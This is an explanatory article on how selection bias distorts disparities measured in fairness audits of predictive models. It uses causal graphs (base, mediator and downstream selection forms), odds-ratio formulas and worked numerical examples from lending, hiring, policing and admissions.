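# Selection bias in algorithmic fairness audits: three causal graphs, their effect on measured disparities, and how to correct for them

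## What a fairness audit measures and who is missing from its data

A fairness audit tests whether a predictive model treats groups of people differently. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to estimate whether someone will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall ill or reoffend. The auditor runs the model on past cases and compares the results across a protected attribute such as race, sex or age. Selection bias is the error that results when those cases differ systematically from the people the model will be used on. It is common because earlier decisions, such as who got a loan or whom the police searched, often determine who leaves a record.

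A bank auditing a model for approving small loans needs to know who repaid in order to count the model's mistakes, but it knows this only for its own past customers. The German credit dataset, a benchmark for research on fair lending, has the same gap. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* that it records whether approved applicants repaid their loans but leaves out everyone the lender rejected.

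Suppose that 600 men and 600 women among a bank's applicants would repay a loan. The model approves 480 of these men (80%) and 360 of these women (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points. In the past, though, loan officers lent to only 400 of these men and 300 of these women, mostly people with strong files, whom the model also scores highly. The model approves 360 of those 400 men (90%) and 264 of those 300 women (88%), so the bank finds a gap of only 2 points when it audits the model on past borrowers. That figure is correct for past borrowers, but it understates the gap among the applicants on whom the model will be used.

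### The target population and the selected records

The target population is the set of people about whom the auditor wants to draw a conclusion. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, call it the reference population and argue that it should be at least the population on which the model will operate. Sometimes there is reason to choose a wider population. For example, women may have learned not to apply to a firm that has often rejected them, and the firm's hires can then look balanced when compared with its applicants. No general rule determines how wide the population should be, so the auditor has to state and defend a choice.

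The choice can change an audit's conclusion. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers at Barcelona's public employment agency and 49.8% of the people hired, with no statistically significant disparity. When the researchers followed candidates through each filtering stage, they found five disparities, including a ratio of 0.786 between the sexes' shortlisting rates for mid-salary vacancies. They report that an audit limited to the scope of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, would have found the system non-discriminatory.

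A little notation is useful from here on. A is the protected attribute, with A = 1 and A = 0 for two groups. Y is the outcome, such as repayment, and Ŷ is the model's prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for a favourable one. The selection variable S equals 1 for people whose records reach the auditor and 0 for everyone else. The true disparity is the value of a fairness metric in the target population, and the apparent disparity is the value of the same metric among people with S = 1. The error is then

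distortion = apparent disparity − true disparity

For the bank, this comes to 2 − 20 = −18 points. Because the true gap is positive, this negative distortion hides part of it. If women had been the favoured group, the same distortion would have exaggerated the gap. A distortion of −25 points would have made the model seem to favour women.

The bank wants to know the approval rate among people in each group who would repay, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A). Its records supply only P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A, S = 1), the rate among those the old loan officers approved. According to Goel and colleagues, the two agree in general only if the model's prediction is independent of the officers' decision among people of the same group and outcome. That is hard to believe when the officers and the model rely on the same features. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because the estimate converges to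 the wrong value. The measured gap between groups could still be correct by chance, if the error were the same in both.

Some filters remove only part of a person's record. With selective labels, the bank keeps rejected applicants' forms and lacks only their repayment outcomes. It can run the model on every applicant and compare approval rates without selection bias, but its estimates of error rates may still be biased. If whole rows are missing, both comparisons may be biased. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which draws the same distinction between observed and true disparity, warns that training a model to look fair on selectively labeled data can shrink the observed disparity without shrinking the true one.

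### The size of a gap and its cause

How large the gap is in the target population is one question. How much of it the protected attribute causes is another, and people often answer one with evidence about the other. The size of the gap in approvals is a plain difference of rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The causal quantity compares two hypothetical situations, one in which everybody belongs to group 1 and one in which everybody belongs to group 0:

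P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0))

Here do(A = 1) means setting A to 1 and letting the consequences follow. The observed disparity and the causal effect of A can differ even with perfect data. If the region where people grow up affects both their religion and their income, and the model scores applicants on income, members of one religion will get fewer loans even though religion did not cause the gap.

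Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, reserve the word "disparity" for a causal effect that runs through at least one unjustified link. One example is the American case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which an employer required a high-school diploma without a business need for it. Race affected who held a diploma, and the diploma affected who got the job, so race affected hiring even if the company never acted on race directly. Auditors mostly use "disparity" for the measured gap, whatever its cause. Their usage is more convenient for studying how that measurement is distorted, with "causal effect" reserved for the quantity Traag and Waltman describe.

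Whether race or sex can be a cause at all is contested, because nobody can assign them in an experiment. Traag and Waltman answer that a hypothetical comparison is enough, though they concede that it is hard to say what else, such as clothes or hairstyle, should change with the attribute. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by linking group membership to other variables through unobserved common causes instead of direct effects. The size of the gap does not depend on whether group membership is a cause. Selection can distort both the gap and a causal estimate, however, and a causal estimate from the bank's customer files would use the same skewed sample as the 2-point gap.

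### Causal graphs and the selection node

A causal graph shows assumptions about which variables affect which others. Each variable is a node, and an arrow X → Y means that X directly affects Y. X is then a parent of Y, and any variable you can reach from X by following the arrows forward is a descendant of X. The arrows cannot form a loop. Data can sometimes rule out a graph, but several graphs usually fit the same data, so drawing one also requires knowledge of how the institution works.

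A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. A path is open if it transmits statistical association, which depends on the nodes in the middle. In a chain, X → Z → Y, the middle variable is a mediator and the path is open. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of the Berkeley admissions data, where gender affects the choice of department and department affects admission. A common cause, X ← Z → Y, also leaves the path open, so X and Y are associated although neither affects the other. In both cases the analyst can block the path by conditioning on Z, which means adjusting for it or looking only at people with the same value of Z.

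Colliders behave the opposite way. In X → Z ← Y, two arrows meet at Z, and the path is blocked until somebody conditions on Z. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections are unrelated, that each affects 10% of a town, and that everybody with either infection goes to the clinic while nobody else does. In the town, 10% of people without an ear infection have a throat infection. At the clinic, all patients without an ear infection have a throat infection, because every patient has at least one of the two. Among patients with an ear infection, the figure is still 10%. A doctor who saw only clinic patients might therefore conclude that ear infections protect against throat infections.

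Conditioning on a descendant of a collider, meaning a variable that the collider influences, has a similar effect. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) includes this case in its definition of collider bias. For example, studying only people who picked up a prescription after visiting the clinic would also link the two infections.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and the graph then implies that they are statistically independent. If at least one path is open, the variables are connected.

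These rules matter to auditors because restricting a dataset is a form of conditioning. Researchers add S to the graph as a node and draw an arrow into it from every variable that affects whose record is included. The chance of selection then depends only on these variables, the parents of S. In *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025), a study of liver transplant listing, S marks the patients who completed the evaluation. If older patients complete it less often, an arrow runs from age to S. An auditor can choose whether to adjust for age but cannot avoid conditioning on S, because every available record has S = 1.

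Auditors can introduce collider bias themselves. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (2020) describes an audit agency that tests a company's model on the agency's own cases, and traces a wrong result from one detection method to collider bias. Suppose that race and salary both affect which suburb people live in, and that a lender's model favours high salaries. If members of one race need a higher salary to get a home in a given suburb, an auditor who compares applicants within that suburb, in order to compare like with like, can miss the model's discrimination against them because their higher salaries offset it.

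Selection bias, confounding and label bias call for different remedies. Confounding is error in a causal estimate that arises when the protected attribute and the outcome share a cause, and it would be present even with complete records. Selection bias comes from who is in the data. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, trace it to conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of it and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. Label bias is error in the recorded outcome. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, analyse it as a mismatch between a proxy label and the thing of interest, as when a firm uses performance reviews as a proxy for employee quality. An auditor may well face more than one of these biases. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 benchmark datasets tied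 to concrete decisions and found selection bias in 85% and proxy-label bias in 69%.

### Three fairness metrics

Most models produce a score R, such as an estimated probability of repayment, then use a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. The common fairness metrics are statements of independence, written with ⊥ for "is independent of" and | for "given".

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups, Ŷ ⊥ A. Its gap is the difference in approval rates defined earlier, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

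Separation requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores whatever their group, R ⊥ A | Y. It implies equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so auditors usually report two gaps, one for y = 1 and one for y = 0:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0)

The bank's 20 points were a gap of this kind, for y = 1.

Sufficiency conditions on the score and compares outcomes, Y ⊥ A | R. A score of 0.7 should go with the same repayment rate in either group, and the gap at a score r is

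P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0)

Adding S = 1 after the bar in each term changes each of these true disparities into the apparent one. Where Y appears in a formula matters a lot when selection depends on outcomes.

A nonzero gap does not by itself show that the data or the model is bad. Pfohl and colleagues note that when outcome rates differ between groups, a model that predicts well for each group tends to satisfy sufficiency but violate both separation and demographic parity. A gap of zero also does not show that bias played no causal role. In a hypothetical example from Traag and Waltman, racial bias affects income, income determines credit limits, and a model predicts those limits from income. The model satisfies sufficiency, but its predictions reproduce the racial disparity.

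### Three ways for selection to enter the graph

For an auditor's purposes, filtered datasets differ in which variables have arrows into S. Three arrangements cover many of the cases auditors meet. In the table, L is any cause of the outcome, M is a mediator, and W is something that happens after the outcome.

| Form | Edges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A → S ← Y, or A → S ← L → Y | Hiring data from union records, where political belief and being hired both affect membership |
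| Mediator | A → M → Y and M → S | Loan data on approved borrowers, where group membership affects income, and income affects both approval and repayment |
| Downstream | Y → W → S, often with A → W as well | Bond decisions that reach the data only because the defendant asked for a review |

The union example comes from *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022). Liberals are more likely to join a union, and so are people who got the job. Even if the employer ignored politics, hiring rates in the union's records would differ between liberals and conservatives. The base form applies if membership is what puts a person in the records. If membership only makes a case more likely to appear there, membership is a separate collider with S as its descendant, and the downstream form applies. The label therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst draws the graph.

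The lending example is more complicated than its row in the table. In Goel and colleagues' graph, past approval depends on the applicant's features and possibly also on the protected attribute. If it depends on both, there is an arrow from A to S, and the data have the base form as well as the mediator form. *Revisiting Sample Selection as a Threat to Internal Validity* finds that selection through a mediator alone does not always bias an estimate of a causal effect within the sample. But the gap in the target population is a different quantity and needs its own analysis.

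The bond example adapts a project that Sariola (2025) proposes in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*. The project would compare cases where the bond amount changed after a request for review with cases where it stayed the same. All of these cases come from defendants who challenged the original amount. A high bond gives defendants more reason to challenge it, and access to a lawyer may differ between groups, so arrows would run from both Y and A into the request. The downstream form also covers records that depend on a consequence of the model's own decision (Ŷ → W → S).

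"Base", "mediator" and "downstream" are convenient labels for these graphs, not established terms. The nearest established term is "post-outcome collider", which Breen and Ermisch use for a problem close to the downstream form in *Using inverse probability weighting to address post-outcome collider bias*.

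## Theory: selection that depends on group and outcome

In the base form, A → S ← Y, a person's group and outcome both affect whether the auditor sees their record. For example, an employer might keep the files of most people it hires, discard many of the others, and keep one group's files more carefully than the other's. An auditor who compares hiring rates in that archive is using records that were filtered differently for each group. The size of the resulting error depends on one ratio for each group.

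### How selection changes a group's outcome rate

For group a, define

δₐ = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

If the employer keeps the files of 80% of the people it hired from a group and 40% of those it rejected, that group's δ is 2. A δ of 1 means the outcome doesn't affect whether the employer keeps a person's file.

By Bayes' theorem, the outcome rate in the records is

P(Y = 1 | A = a, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) × P(Y = 1 | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a)

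The same equation holds with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Dividing one by the other cancels the term P(S = 1 | A = a) and leaves

odds in the records = δₐ × odds in the target population

where the odds are the probability of a positive outcome divided by the probability of a negative one. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, prove this as a theorem. They also show that it holds separately for every combination of features, as long as features affect selection only through group and outcome. In terms of rates, a true rate p turns into δₐp / (δₐp + 1 − p).

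For example, two groups of 1,000 people might each have a 50% outcome rate. In group 0, the filter keeps 80% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, so the records hold 400 positives and 200 negatives, a rate of 66.7%. In group 1, it keeps 80% of both, which leaves 400 of each and a rate of 50%. The auditor finds a gap of 16.7 points to the disadvantage of group 1, although the true gap is zero.

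Group 1's records give the correct outcome rate. The whole error comes from group 0, whose missing records are mostly negatives. The number of records does not affect the rate. If the filter kept only 8% of group 1's positives and 8% of its negatives, the group's rate would still be 50%. A group can therefore be badly under-represented without any distortion of its outcome rate, and equal headcounts do not show that the rates are right. An auditor who knew the fraction of positives and negatives kept in each group could reweight the records and recover the 50% rate in both groups, but those fractions cannot be calculated from the records alone.

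The same filter can hide a gap, reverse it or exaggerate it, depending on the true rates. Gaps in the table are group 1 minus group 0.

| True rates, group 0 and group 1 | True gap | Rates in the records | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 66.7% and 50% | −16.7 points |
| 40% and 60% | +20 points | 57.1% and 60% | +2.9 points |
| 40% and 50% | +10 points | 57.1% and 50% | −7.1 points |
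| 60% and 50% | −10 points | 75% and 50% | −25 points |

In the second row a gap of 20 points has almost vanished. An auditor with a tolerance of 5 points would pass this employer.

When the outcome is rare, the distortion looks small in percentage points. If the true rate is 1% in both groups, the recorded rates are about 2% and 1%. The gap is only one point, but one group appears to have twice the rate of the other.

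### Equal δ protects the odds ratio but not the gap

The odds ratio divides group 1's odds by group 0's. Selection multiplies each group's odds by its own δ, so

odds ratio in the records = true odds ratio × δ₁ / δ₀

If δ is the same in both groups, the odds ratio doesn't change, however strong the filter is. A true gap of zero also stays at zero, but any other gap generally changes. For example, if δ is 2 in both groups, true rates of 50% and 80% become 66.7% and 88.9% in the records, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22. With true rates of 20% and 50%, the same filter widens the gap from 30 points to 33, and in both examples the odds ratio stays at 4.

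Epidemiologists usually state the condition in terms of interaction. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, write the chance of selection, with the coefficients renamed here, as

log P(S = 1 | A, Y) = θ₀ + θ₁A + θ₂Y + θ₃AY

In this notation, δ₁/δ₀ = exp(θ₃). When θ₃ is zero, the effects of group and outcome on selection multiply, and selection does not change the odds ratio. It can still change the risk ratio, which divides one group's rate by the other's, because the error in the risk ratio also depends on θ₂. This matters for audits because the common metrics are differences or ratios of rates, and very few auditors report odds.

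A filter is unlikely to be exactly multiplicative, and sometimes it cannot be. In the worked example, a positive outcome doubles the chance of selection in group 0, and belonging to group 1 doubles it among negatives. For the effects to multiply, the filter would have to keep 160% of group 1's positives. An analyst also cannot treat a logistic model of selection that shows no interaction as evidence that the effects multiply. Gkatzionis and colleagues simulated logistic and other selection processes with ten million records each, and found that the bias varied in proportion to the interaction term from a fitted log-additive model, but not to the one in the true selection model.

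The direction of the error also depends on the interaction. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with two hospital samples adapted from a 1946 paper by the statistician Joseph Berkson. Diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated in the population, and each makes a person more likely to enter the hospital sample. The percentages are the chances of entering it.

| | Neither disease | Diabetes only | Gallbladder only | Both | Odds ratio in hospital |
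|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.41% | 0.56% | 0.45% | 0.93% | 1.50 |
| Second sample | 0.5% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 0.31 |

The diseases look positively related in the first sample, where having both raises the chance of selection by more than the product of their separate effects, and negatively related in the second, where having both raises it by less than the product. So an auditor who knows only that group membership and a good outcome each make a record more likely to be selected cannot tell whether selection biases the measured gap upward or downward.

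Jiang and Ding (2016) prove in *The Directions of Selection Bias* that if group and outcome push selection in the same direction, and their interaction is zero or negative, the odds ratio in the records is at most the true one. The filter in the worked example meets both conditions. With true rates of 40% and 60%, the odds ratio is 2.25 in the population and 1.125 in the records. An auditor who saw 1.125 and accepted the two conditions could conclude that group 1 has the higher true rate, without knowing any of the keeping rates. With true rates of 40% and 50%, the odds ratio in the records is 0.75. The auditor could then conclude only that the true odds ratio is at least 0.75, which isn't enough to tell which group has the higher rate.

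### A fair model can look unfair on selected records

The gap discussed so far is in outcomes. An auditor usually also wants to compare a model's predictions across groups. Selection affects this comparison less directly, by changing the mix of people on whom the auditor runs the model.

Suppose that half of each group has a degree, and that 80% of people with a degree and 20% of people without one have a positive outcome. A model uses exactly these probabilities as its scores, so its average score is 50% in both groups. In group 0, the filter from the worked example keeps more graduates than non-graduates, because graduates have more positive outcomes. The group's records then contain 360 graduates and 240 others, which raises the model's average score to 56%, while the average for group 1 is still 50%. The auditor therefore finds a 6-point gap, even though the model is correct for everyone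 and treats the groups equally in the target population.

Favier and colleagues show that this holds generally. They start from a population with equal outcome rates and pass it through a filter. If the filter favours positives in one group and is neutral or favours negatives in the other, the correct model has a nonzero gap in the records, as long as the features carry some information about the outcome in the group the filter distorts. If the filter favours the same outcome in both groups, the gap may or may not disappear.

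Training a model until its gap on such records is zero therefore pushes it away from the correct model. Favier and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues, who generated fair artificial data, corrupted it in controlled ways and trained several models on it. The fairness-aware models coped with wrong labels but did badly under selection bias, except for one that measured its disparity on an unbiased, unlabelled validation set. Selection changes the mix of people in the data and so can change a model's demographic parity gap, whereas wrong labels leave both unchanged.

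Favier and colleagues' experiments support part of this. They generated group and outcome independently, added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias, and averaged the results of ten runs. Adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model when a second model can predict the protected attribute from its output, performed best against label bias. Under selection bias it did worse and disadvantaged one group. Reweighing, which weights records by group and outcome and should in theory suit selection bias, also fell short. They could not explain this but suspect the random forest classifier they used. The theorem therefore gives good reason to distrust a zero gap on selected records, but it does not show which training method works.

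The result for individual feature profiles also assumes that features have no effect on selection once group and outcome are known. The bank's old loan officers violated this assumption by choosing applicants with strong files. The formula for a whole group's odds does not require it, because that formula follows from Bayes' theorem alone.

### Closed forms for binary and linear models

Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, derive formulas for the bias that a collider W causes. In their labour-union example, W is union membership. Suppose 1,000 conservatives and 1,000 liberals apply for jobs, and the employer, who ignores politics, hires half of each group. Among conservatives, 40% of those hired and 10% of those rejected are union members. Among liberals, the figures are 60% and 40%. The union's records then show the employer hired 200 of 250 conservatives (80%)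 and 300 of 500 liberals (60%).

Conservatives in these records usually joined because of the job, while liberals may well have joined for political reasons, so membership is weaker evidence that a liberal was hired. Here δ is 4 for conservatives and 1.5 for liberals. If 80% of hired liberals and 20% of rejected ones had joined, δ would be 4 in both groups and the gap would disappear, even though politics and hiring would both still affect membership.

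For two groups of equal size, the formula of Binkytė and colleagues for binary variables can be rearranged as

bias = ½ [P(W = 1 | A = 0) − P(W = 1 | A = 1)] × [(r₀₁ − r₀₀) + (r₁₁ − r₁₀)]

where r₀₁ is the outcome rate among people with A = 0 and W = 1, and so on. With liberals as A = 1, the union example gives ½ × (0.25 − 0.50) × (0.40 + 0.20) = −0.075, a bias of 7.5 points against liberals. The records showed 20.

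The two figures differ because only one includes non-members. Binkytė and colleagues calculate the gap among members and the gap among non-members, then average the two, weighted by the number of people in each. The gap is 20 points among members but zero among non-members, where the employer hired 40% of both groups, so the average is below 20. An auditor who has only the union's records can calculate only the members' gap and gets the full 20.

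The formula gives zero when W is equally common in both groups, or when W and the outcome are related in opposite ways in the two groups and these relations cancel. It gives large values when W is much more common in one group and strongly related to the outcome in the same direction in both. These conditions do not apply when records are dropped. In the earlier example of two groups with 50% outcome rates, if the filter keeps 60% of group 1's positives and negatives instead of 80%, it keeps 60% of each group overall, so the formula gives a bias of zero. However, the outcome rate in the remaining records is still 50% for group 1 and 66.7% for the other group.

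In the linear version, α is the effect of A on Y, η the effect of A on W, and ε the effect of Y on W, with every variable scaled to mean zero and variance one. The bias simplifies to

−ε(1 − α²)(η + αε) / (1 − (η + αε)²)

If A has no effect on Y, α is zero and this becomes −ηε / (1 − η²). Ordinary regression algebra confirms it. The coefficient on A in a regression of Y on A and W is

[cov(A, Y) − cov(A, W) × cov(Y, W)] / [1 − cov(A, W)²]

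and with no true effect the three covariances are 0, η and ε. Two arrows of 0.5 produce a coefficient of −0.33 where the truth is zero. The sign is negative when the two arrows have the same sign and positive when they have opposite signs.

The linear bias is zero when the outcome does not affect W (ε = 0), or when A's direct effect on W exactly offsets its effect through Y (η = −αε). Removing the arrow from A to W eliminates the bias only if A does not affect Y, because otherwise A still affects W through Y. Binkytė and colleagues let each effect range from −1 to 1 in a model with unit noise and unscaled variables, and found that the bias ranges from −1 to +1. It is −1 when all three effects are 1, and +1 when α is −1, one of the other two is 1 and the other is −1. In both cases the bias completely cancels the true effect, so an analyst could find no discrimination even when it is as strong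 as the model allows.

These linear results, like the binary formula, assume that the analyst has everyone's data and adjusts for the collider. Dropping records can give a different answer for the same causal graph. For a continuous, normally distributed outcome, Gkatzionis and colleagues find that log-additive selection changes the slope by θ₃ times the outcome's residual variance, so the slope does not change if there is no interaction. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when two unrelated causes both raise the chance of a binary collider, adjusting for it in a linear regression always makes them look negatively related. But in the first of the two hospital samples, keeping only the patients made the diseases look positively related. Using −ηε / (1 − η²) to estimate the bias from missing records can therefore give the wrong sign.

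Binkytė and colleagues also measured collider bias in benchmark datasets. In a dataset on crime in American communities, conditioning on variables such as poverty, unemployment or divorce reversed the measured disparity. But calling this collider bias depends on their causal graph, which an algorithm inferred from the data and which makes poverty an effect of both race and violence. If poverty contributes to violence instead, it is a mediator, and the shift they measured is not collider bias. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* acknowledges that different discovery algorithms can produce quite different graphs from the same dataset.

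### Why the records cannot reveal their own filter

A better algorithm would not always help, because different causes can produce identical records. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses police stops as an example. Officers stop people, search them for drugs and record the result, and the records show a higher rate of drug possession in one racial group. The structure could be Race → Drugs, with stops unrelated to either, or it could be Race → Selected ← H → Drugs, where H is something the officers noticed but did not write down. In the second structure, race and drugs are unrelated in the population, but they become associated through H among people who were stopped, because the stop is a collider between race and H.

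Suppose the police stop 100 people from each of two groups of 1,000, and find drugs on 30 people from group 0 and 10 from group 1. Both of these situations produce exactly those records:

- In group 0, 300 people carry drugs. In group 1, 100 do. The police stop people at random in both groups.
- In each group, 100 people carry drugs. In each group 200 people behave nervously, and 60 of those 200 carry drugs. The police stop half of the nervous people in group 0 and nobody else there, but stop people in group 1 at random.

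The number of stops, the share of each group stopped and the number of finds are the same in both situations. In the second, the group that officers stop without grounds has the lower rate of finds, so the records could lead a police force to send more officers after the group it already treats with more restraint. With other stopping rules, the records could instead lead it to send more officers after the group it stops without grounds. Loftus and colleagues worry about the resulting feedback loop, in which police use records from discriminatory stops to justify more of them.

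The odds ratio in these records, group 0 relative to group 1, is about 3.9. By the δ formula, this equals the true odds ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two δs. Only this product can be calculated from the records, so the true ratio could be 3.9 with equal filters, 1 with filters that differ by a factor of 3.9, or anything in between. Favier and colleagues prove that, for any observed gap, some filter of this kind can turn a population with equal outcome rates into the observed data.

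Features narrow the possibilities a little. Suppose that people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group, and that selection depends only on group and outcome. Then, in the selected data, the ratio between the two groups' odds of a good outcome must be the same for every feature profile. In one of Favier and colleagues' toy datasets, women's odds are two thirds of men's at both the master's and doctoral levels, which is consistent with these assumptions. In another, the ratio varies with the degree, so the two assumptions cannot both hold. But a constant ratio does not establish that selection caused the disparity, because an employer who cut every woman's odds by a third would produce the same pattern.

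Loftus and colleagues note that if race affects drug possession and selection also distorts the records, standard adjustments that remove the association between race and drugs cannot separate the two effects. To distinguish these effects, they suggest using knowledge of the causal graph or running a controlled experiment. In the example, officers could search a random sample of each group. They would find drugs on about 30% of group 0 in the first situation and about 10% in the second.

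## Theory: selection on a mediator

In the mediator form, A → M → Y and M → S, the records contain people who got past an intermediate step that depends on their group and affects their outcome. Employment is such a step in research on pay. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of education on wages from data on employed people means conditioning on employment, which education can influence. Such a filter can distort a disparity even if it does not depend directly on the outcome, because it removes the part of the disparity that runs through the step. If an unrecorded factor affects both the step and the outcome, the filter also creates a new association. In the simplest case, the filter keeps exactly the people with M = 1.

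### The path that selection removes

Suppose an employer gives internships to 80% of applicants in group 0 and 40% in group 1, choosing at random within each group. Later, 60% of the former interns and 20% of the other applicants get a permanent job, whichever group they belong to. The true rates are

group 0: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

group 1: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

so group 1 is 16 points behind. An auditor who has files only on former interns finds a rate of 60% in both groups and no gap. The whole disparity ran through the internships, and everybody in the files had one.

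Write pₐ for the share of group a with M = 1, and r₁ and r₀ for the outcome rates of people with and without it. If group membership affects the outcome only through M, the true gap is

(p₁ − p₀) × (r₁ − r₀) = (0.4 − 0.8) × (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.16

The interns' files supply only r₁. An auditor who learned both internship rates from another source would still lack r₀, and the same files would be consistent with very different true gaps. The gap would be −24 points if none of the other applicants got a permanent job, zero if 60% of them did, and 16 points with group 1 ahead if all of them did.

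If a filter keeps only people with M = 1, a group's recorded rate exceeds its true rate by the share of the group that the filter drops, times the difference in outcome rates between the people it keeps and the people it drops. Here the excess is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points for group 1 and 0.2 × 40 = 8 points for group 0. Both groups' outcomes therefore look better than they are, by 16 points more for group 1 than for group 0.

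Sometimes nobody can have the outcome without passing the filter, as when an employer hires only people it has interviewed. Then r₀ is zero, and a group's true rate is its rate in the records times its chance of passing. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, use this fact to write the ratio of the two groups' true rates as

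true ratio = apparent ratio × (odds of group 1 in the records / odds of group 1 in the population)

where the odds of group 1 are its headcount divided by group 0's. If group 1 makes up 80% of the records but only 25% of the population, the correction factor is (0.8/0.2) / (0.25/0.75) = 12. Equal rates in the records would then hide a twelvefold disparity. In the base form headcounts reveal nothing about outcome rates, but here they contain the missing part of the disparity.

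Many filters remove only some of the people with M = 0. If the files cover 80% of former interns and 40% of other applicants, the recorded rates are 55.6% and 42.9%, and the gap shrinks from 16 points to 12.7. The same filter can also widen a gap. It doubles each group's recorded odds of having had an internship, and the previous section's arithmetic applies to those odds. With internship rates of 50% and 20%, the true gap is 12 points and the recorded gap is 13.3.

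### The path that selection opens

In practice, employers choose interns partly for qualities that the files don't record, such as how someone came across in an interview, and these qualities may also affect how that person does later. If U is such a quality, M is a collider between A and U, and keeping only people with M = 1 opens the path A → M ← U → Y. This is the base form's path A → S ← L → Y with one more step before selection.

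To see the opened path alone, take a case where M has no effect on the outcome. A university wants to compare how two groups of applicants do in a licensing exam, but it has results only for those it admitted. Half of each group is well prepared. Of the well-prepared applicants 80% pass the exam, and of the others 20%, and neither group membership nor admission makes any difference to that. The university admits 80% of group 0 without regard to preparation. From group 1 it admits 80% of the well prepared and 20% of the rest. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the records look like this:

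| | Well prepared | Others | Passed the exam | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, admitted | 400 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Group 1, admitted | 400 | 100 | 340 | 68% |

The true pass rate is 50% in both groups, but the group that faced the stricter filter looks 18 points better because most of its weaker applicants are missing from the data.

As in the base form, strictness alone would not have distorted the rates. The gap arises because a well-prepared applicant from group 1 is four times as likely to get in as a poorly prepared one, while in group 0 both are equally likely to get in. If the factor were four in both groups, say with admission rates of 80% for well-prepared and 20% for poorly prepared applicants in group 0, and 40% and 10% in group 1, both groups would have a measured pass rate of 68%. The measured gap would then be correct, although both pass rates would still be wrong.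 *Revisiting Sample Selection as a Threat to Internal Validity* warns that exceptions of this sort often rest on assumptions that must hold exactly, though some are plausible.

Traag and Waltman suspect that a disputed result about mentoring in science reflects a path opened by selection. A 2020 paper, since retracted after several kinds of criticism, reported that junior scientists with women as mentors received fewer citations than those with men as mentors. Its data covered only people who remained active in research. If women are more likely to leave academia when their mentor is a man, those who stay will on average be more talented than the women who stayed with a woman's support, and they will collect more citations even if the mentor's gender has no effect on citations. The 2020 paper recommended pairing women with men as mentors, which under these assumptions would drive more women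 out. Traag and Waltman offer the model as an illustration and do not claim that it is realistic.

### When the two effects add and when they cancel

Internships probably help people and also go to abler people, so both effects are likely to occur together. Suppose that an applicant with neither an internship nor high ability has a 10% chance of a permanent job, that an internship adds 20 points and that high ability adds 50. Half of each group has high ability, and group membership has no direct effect. If uₐ is the share of group a's interns with high ability, the distortion in percentage points is

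20 × (p₀ − p₁) + 50 × (u₁ − u₀)

The first term is the effect of removing the path through internships, and the second comes from the path through ability. Each pair of internship rates in the table lists the rate for people with high ability first, then the rate for everyone else. Gaps are group 1 minus group 0.

| Internship rates, group 0 | Internship rates, group 1 | True rates, groups 0 and 1 | True gap | Recorded rates, groups 0 and 1 | Apparent gap |
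|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 51%, 45% | −6 | 55%, 70% | +15 |
| 90%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 45% | −5 | 60%, 55% | −5 |
| 80%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 47%, 45% | −2 | 63.3%, 55% | −8.3 |

In the first row, the employer gives group 1 fewer internships and is choosier about which of its members get them. These effects shift the measured gap in group 1's favor by 6 and 15 points, turning a deficit into a large lead. In the second row, the employer still gives group 1 fewer internships but is choosier with group 0. The effects are +5 and −5, so the auditor measures the correct gap even though each group's rate is 10 points too high. In the third row, the effect of the opened path outweighs that of the removed one and makes the measured disparity four times the true one.

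An auditor who knows that group 1 received fewer internships, and that internships help, can therefore work out the direction of the first term. Working out the direction of the total also requires knowing in which group the employer selected more strongly on ability, and the files don't record ability. A direct effect of group membership that was the same for everyone would not change the distortion, because it would change the true gap and the apparent gap by the same amount.

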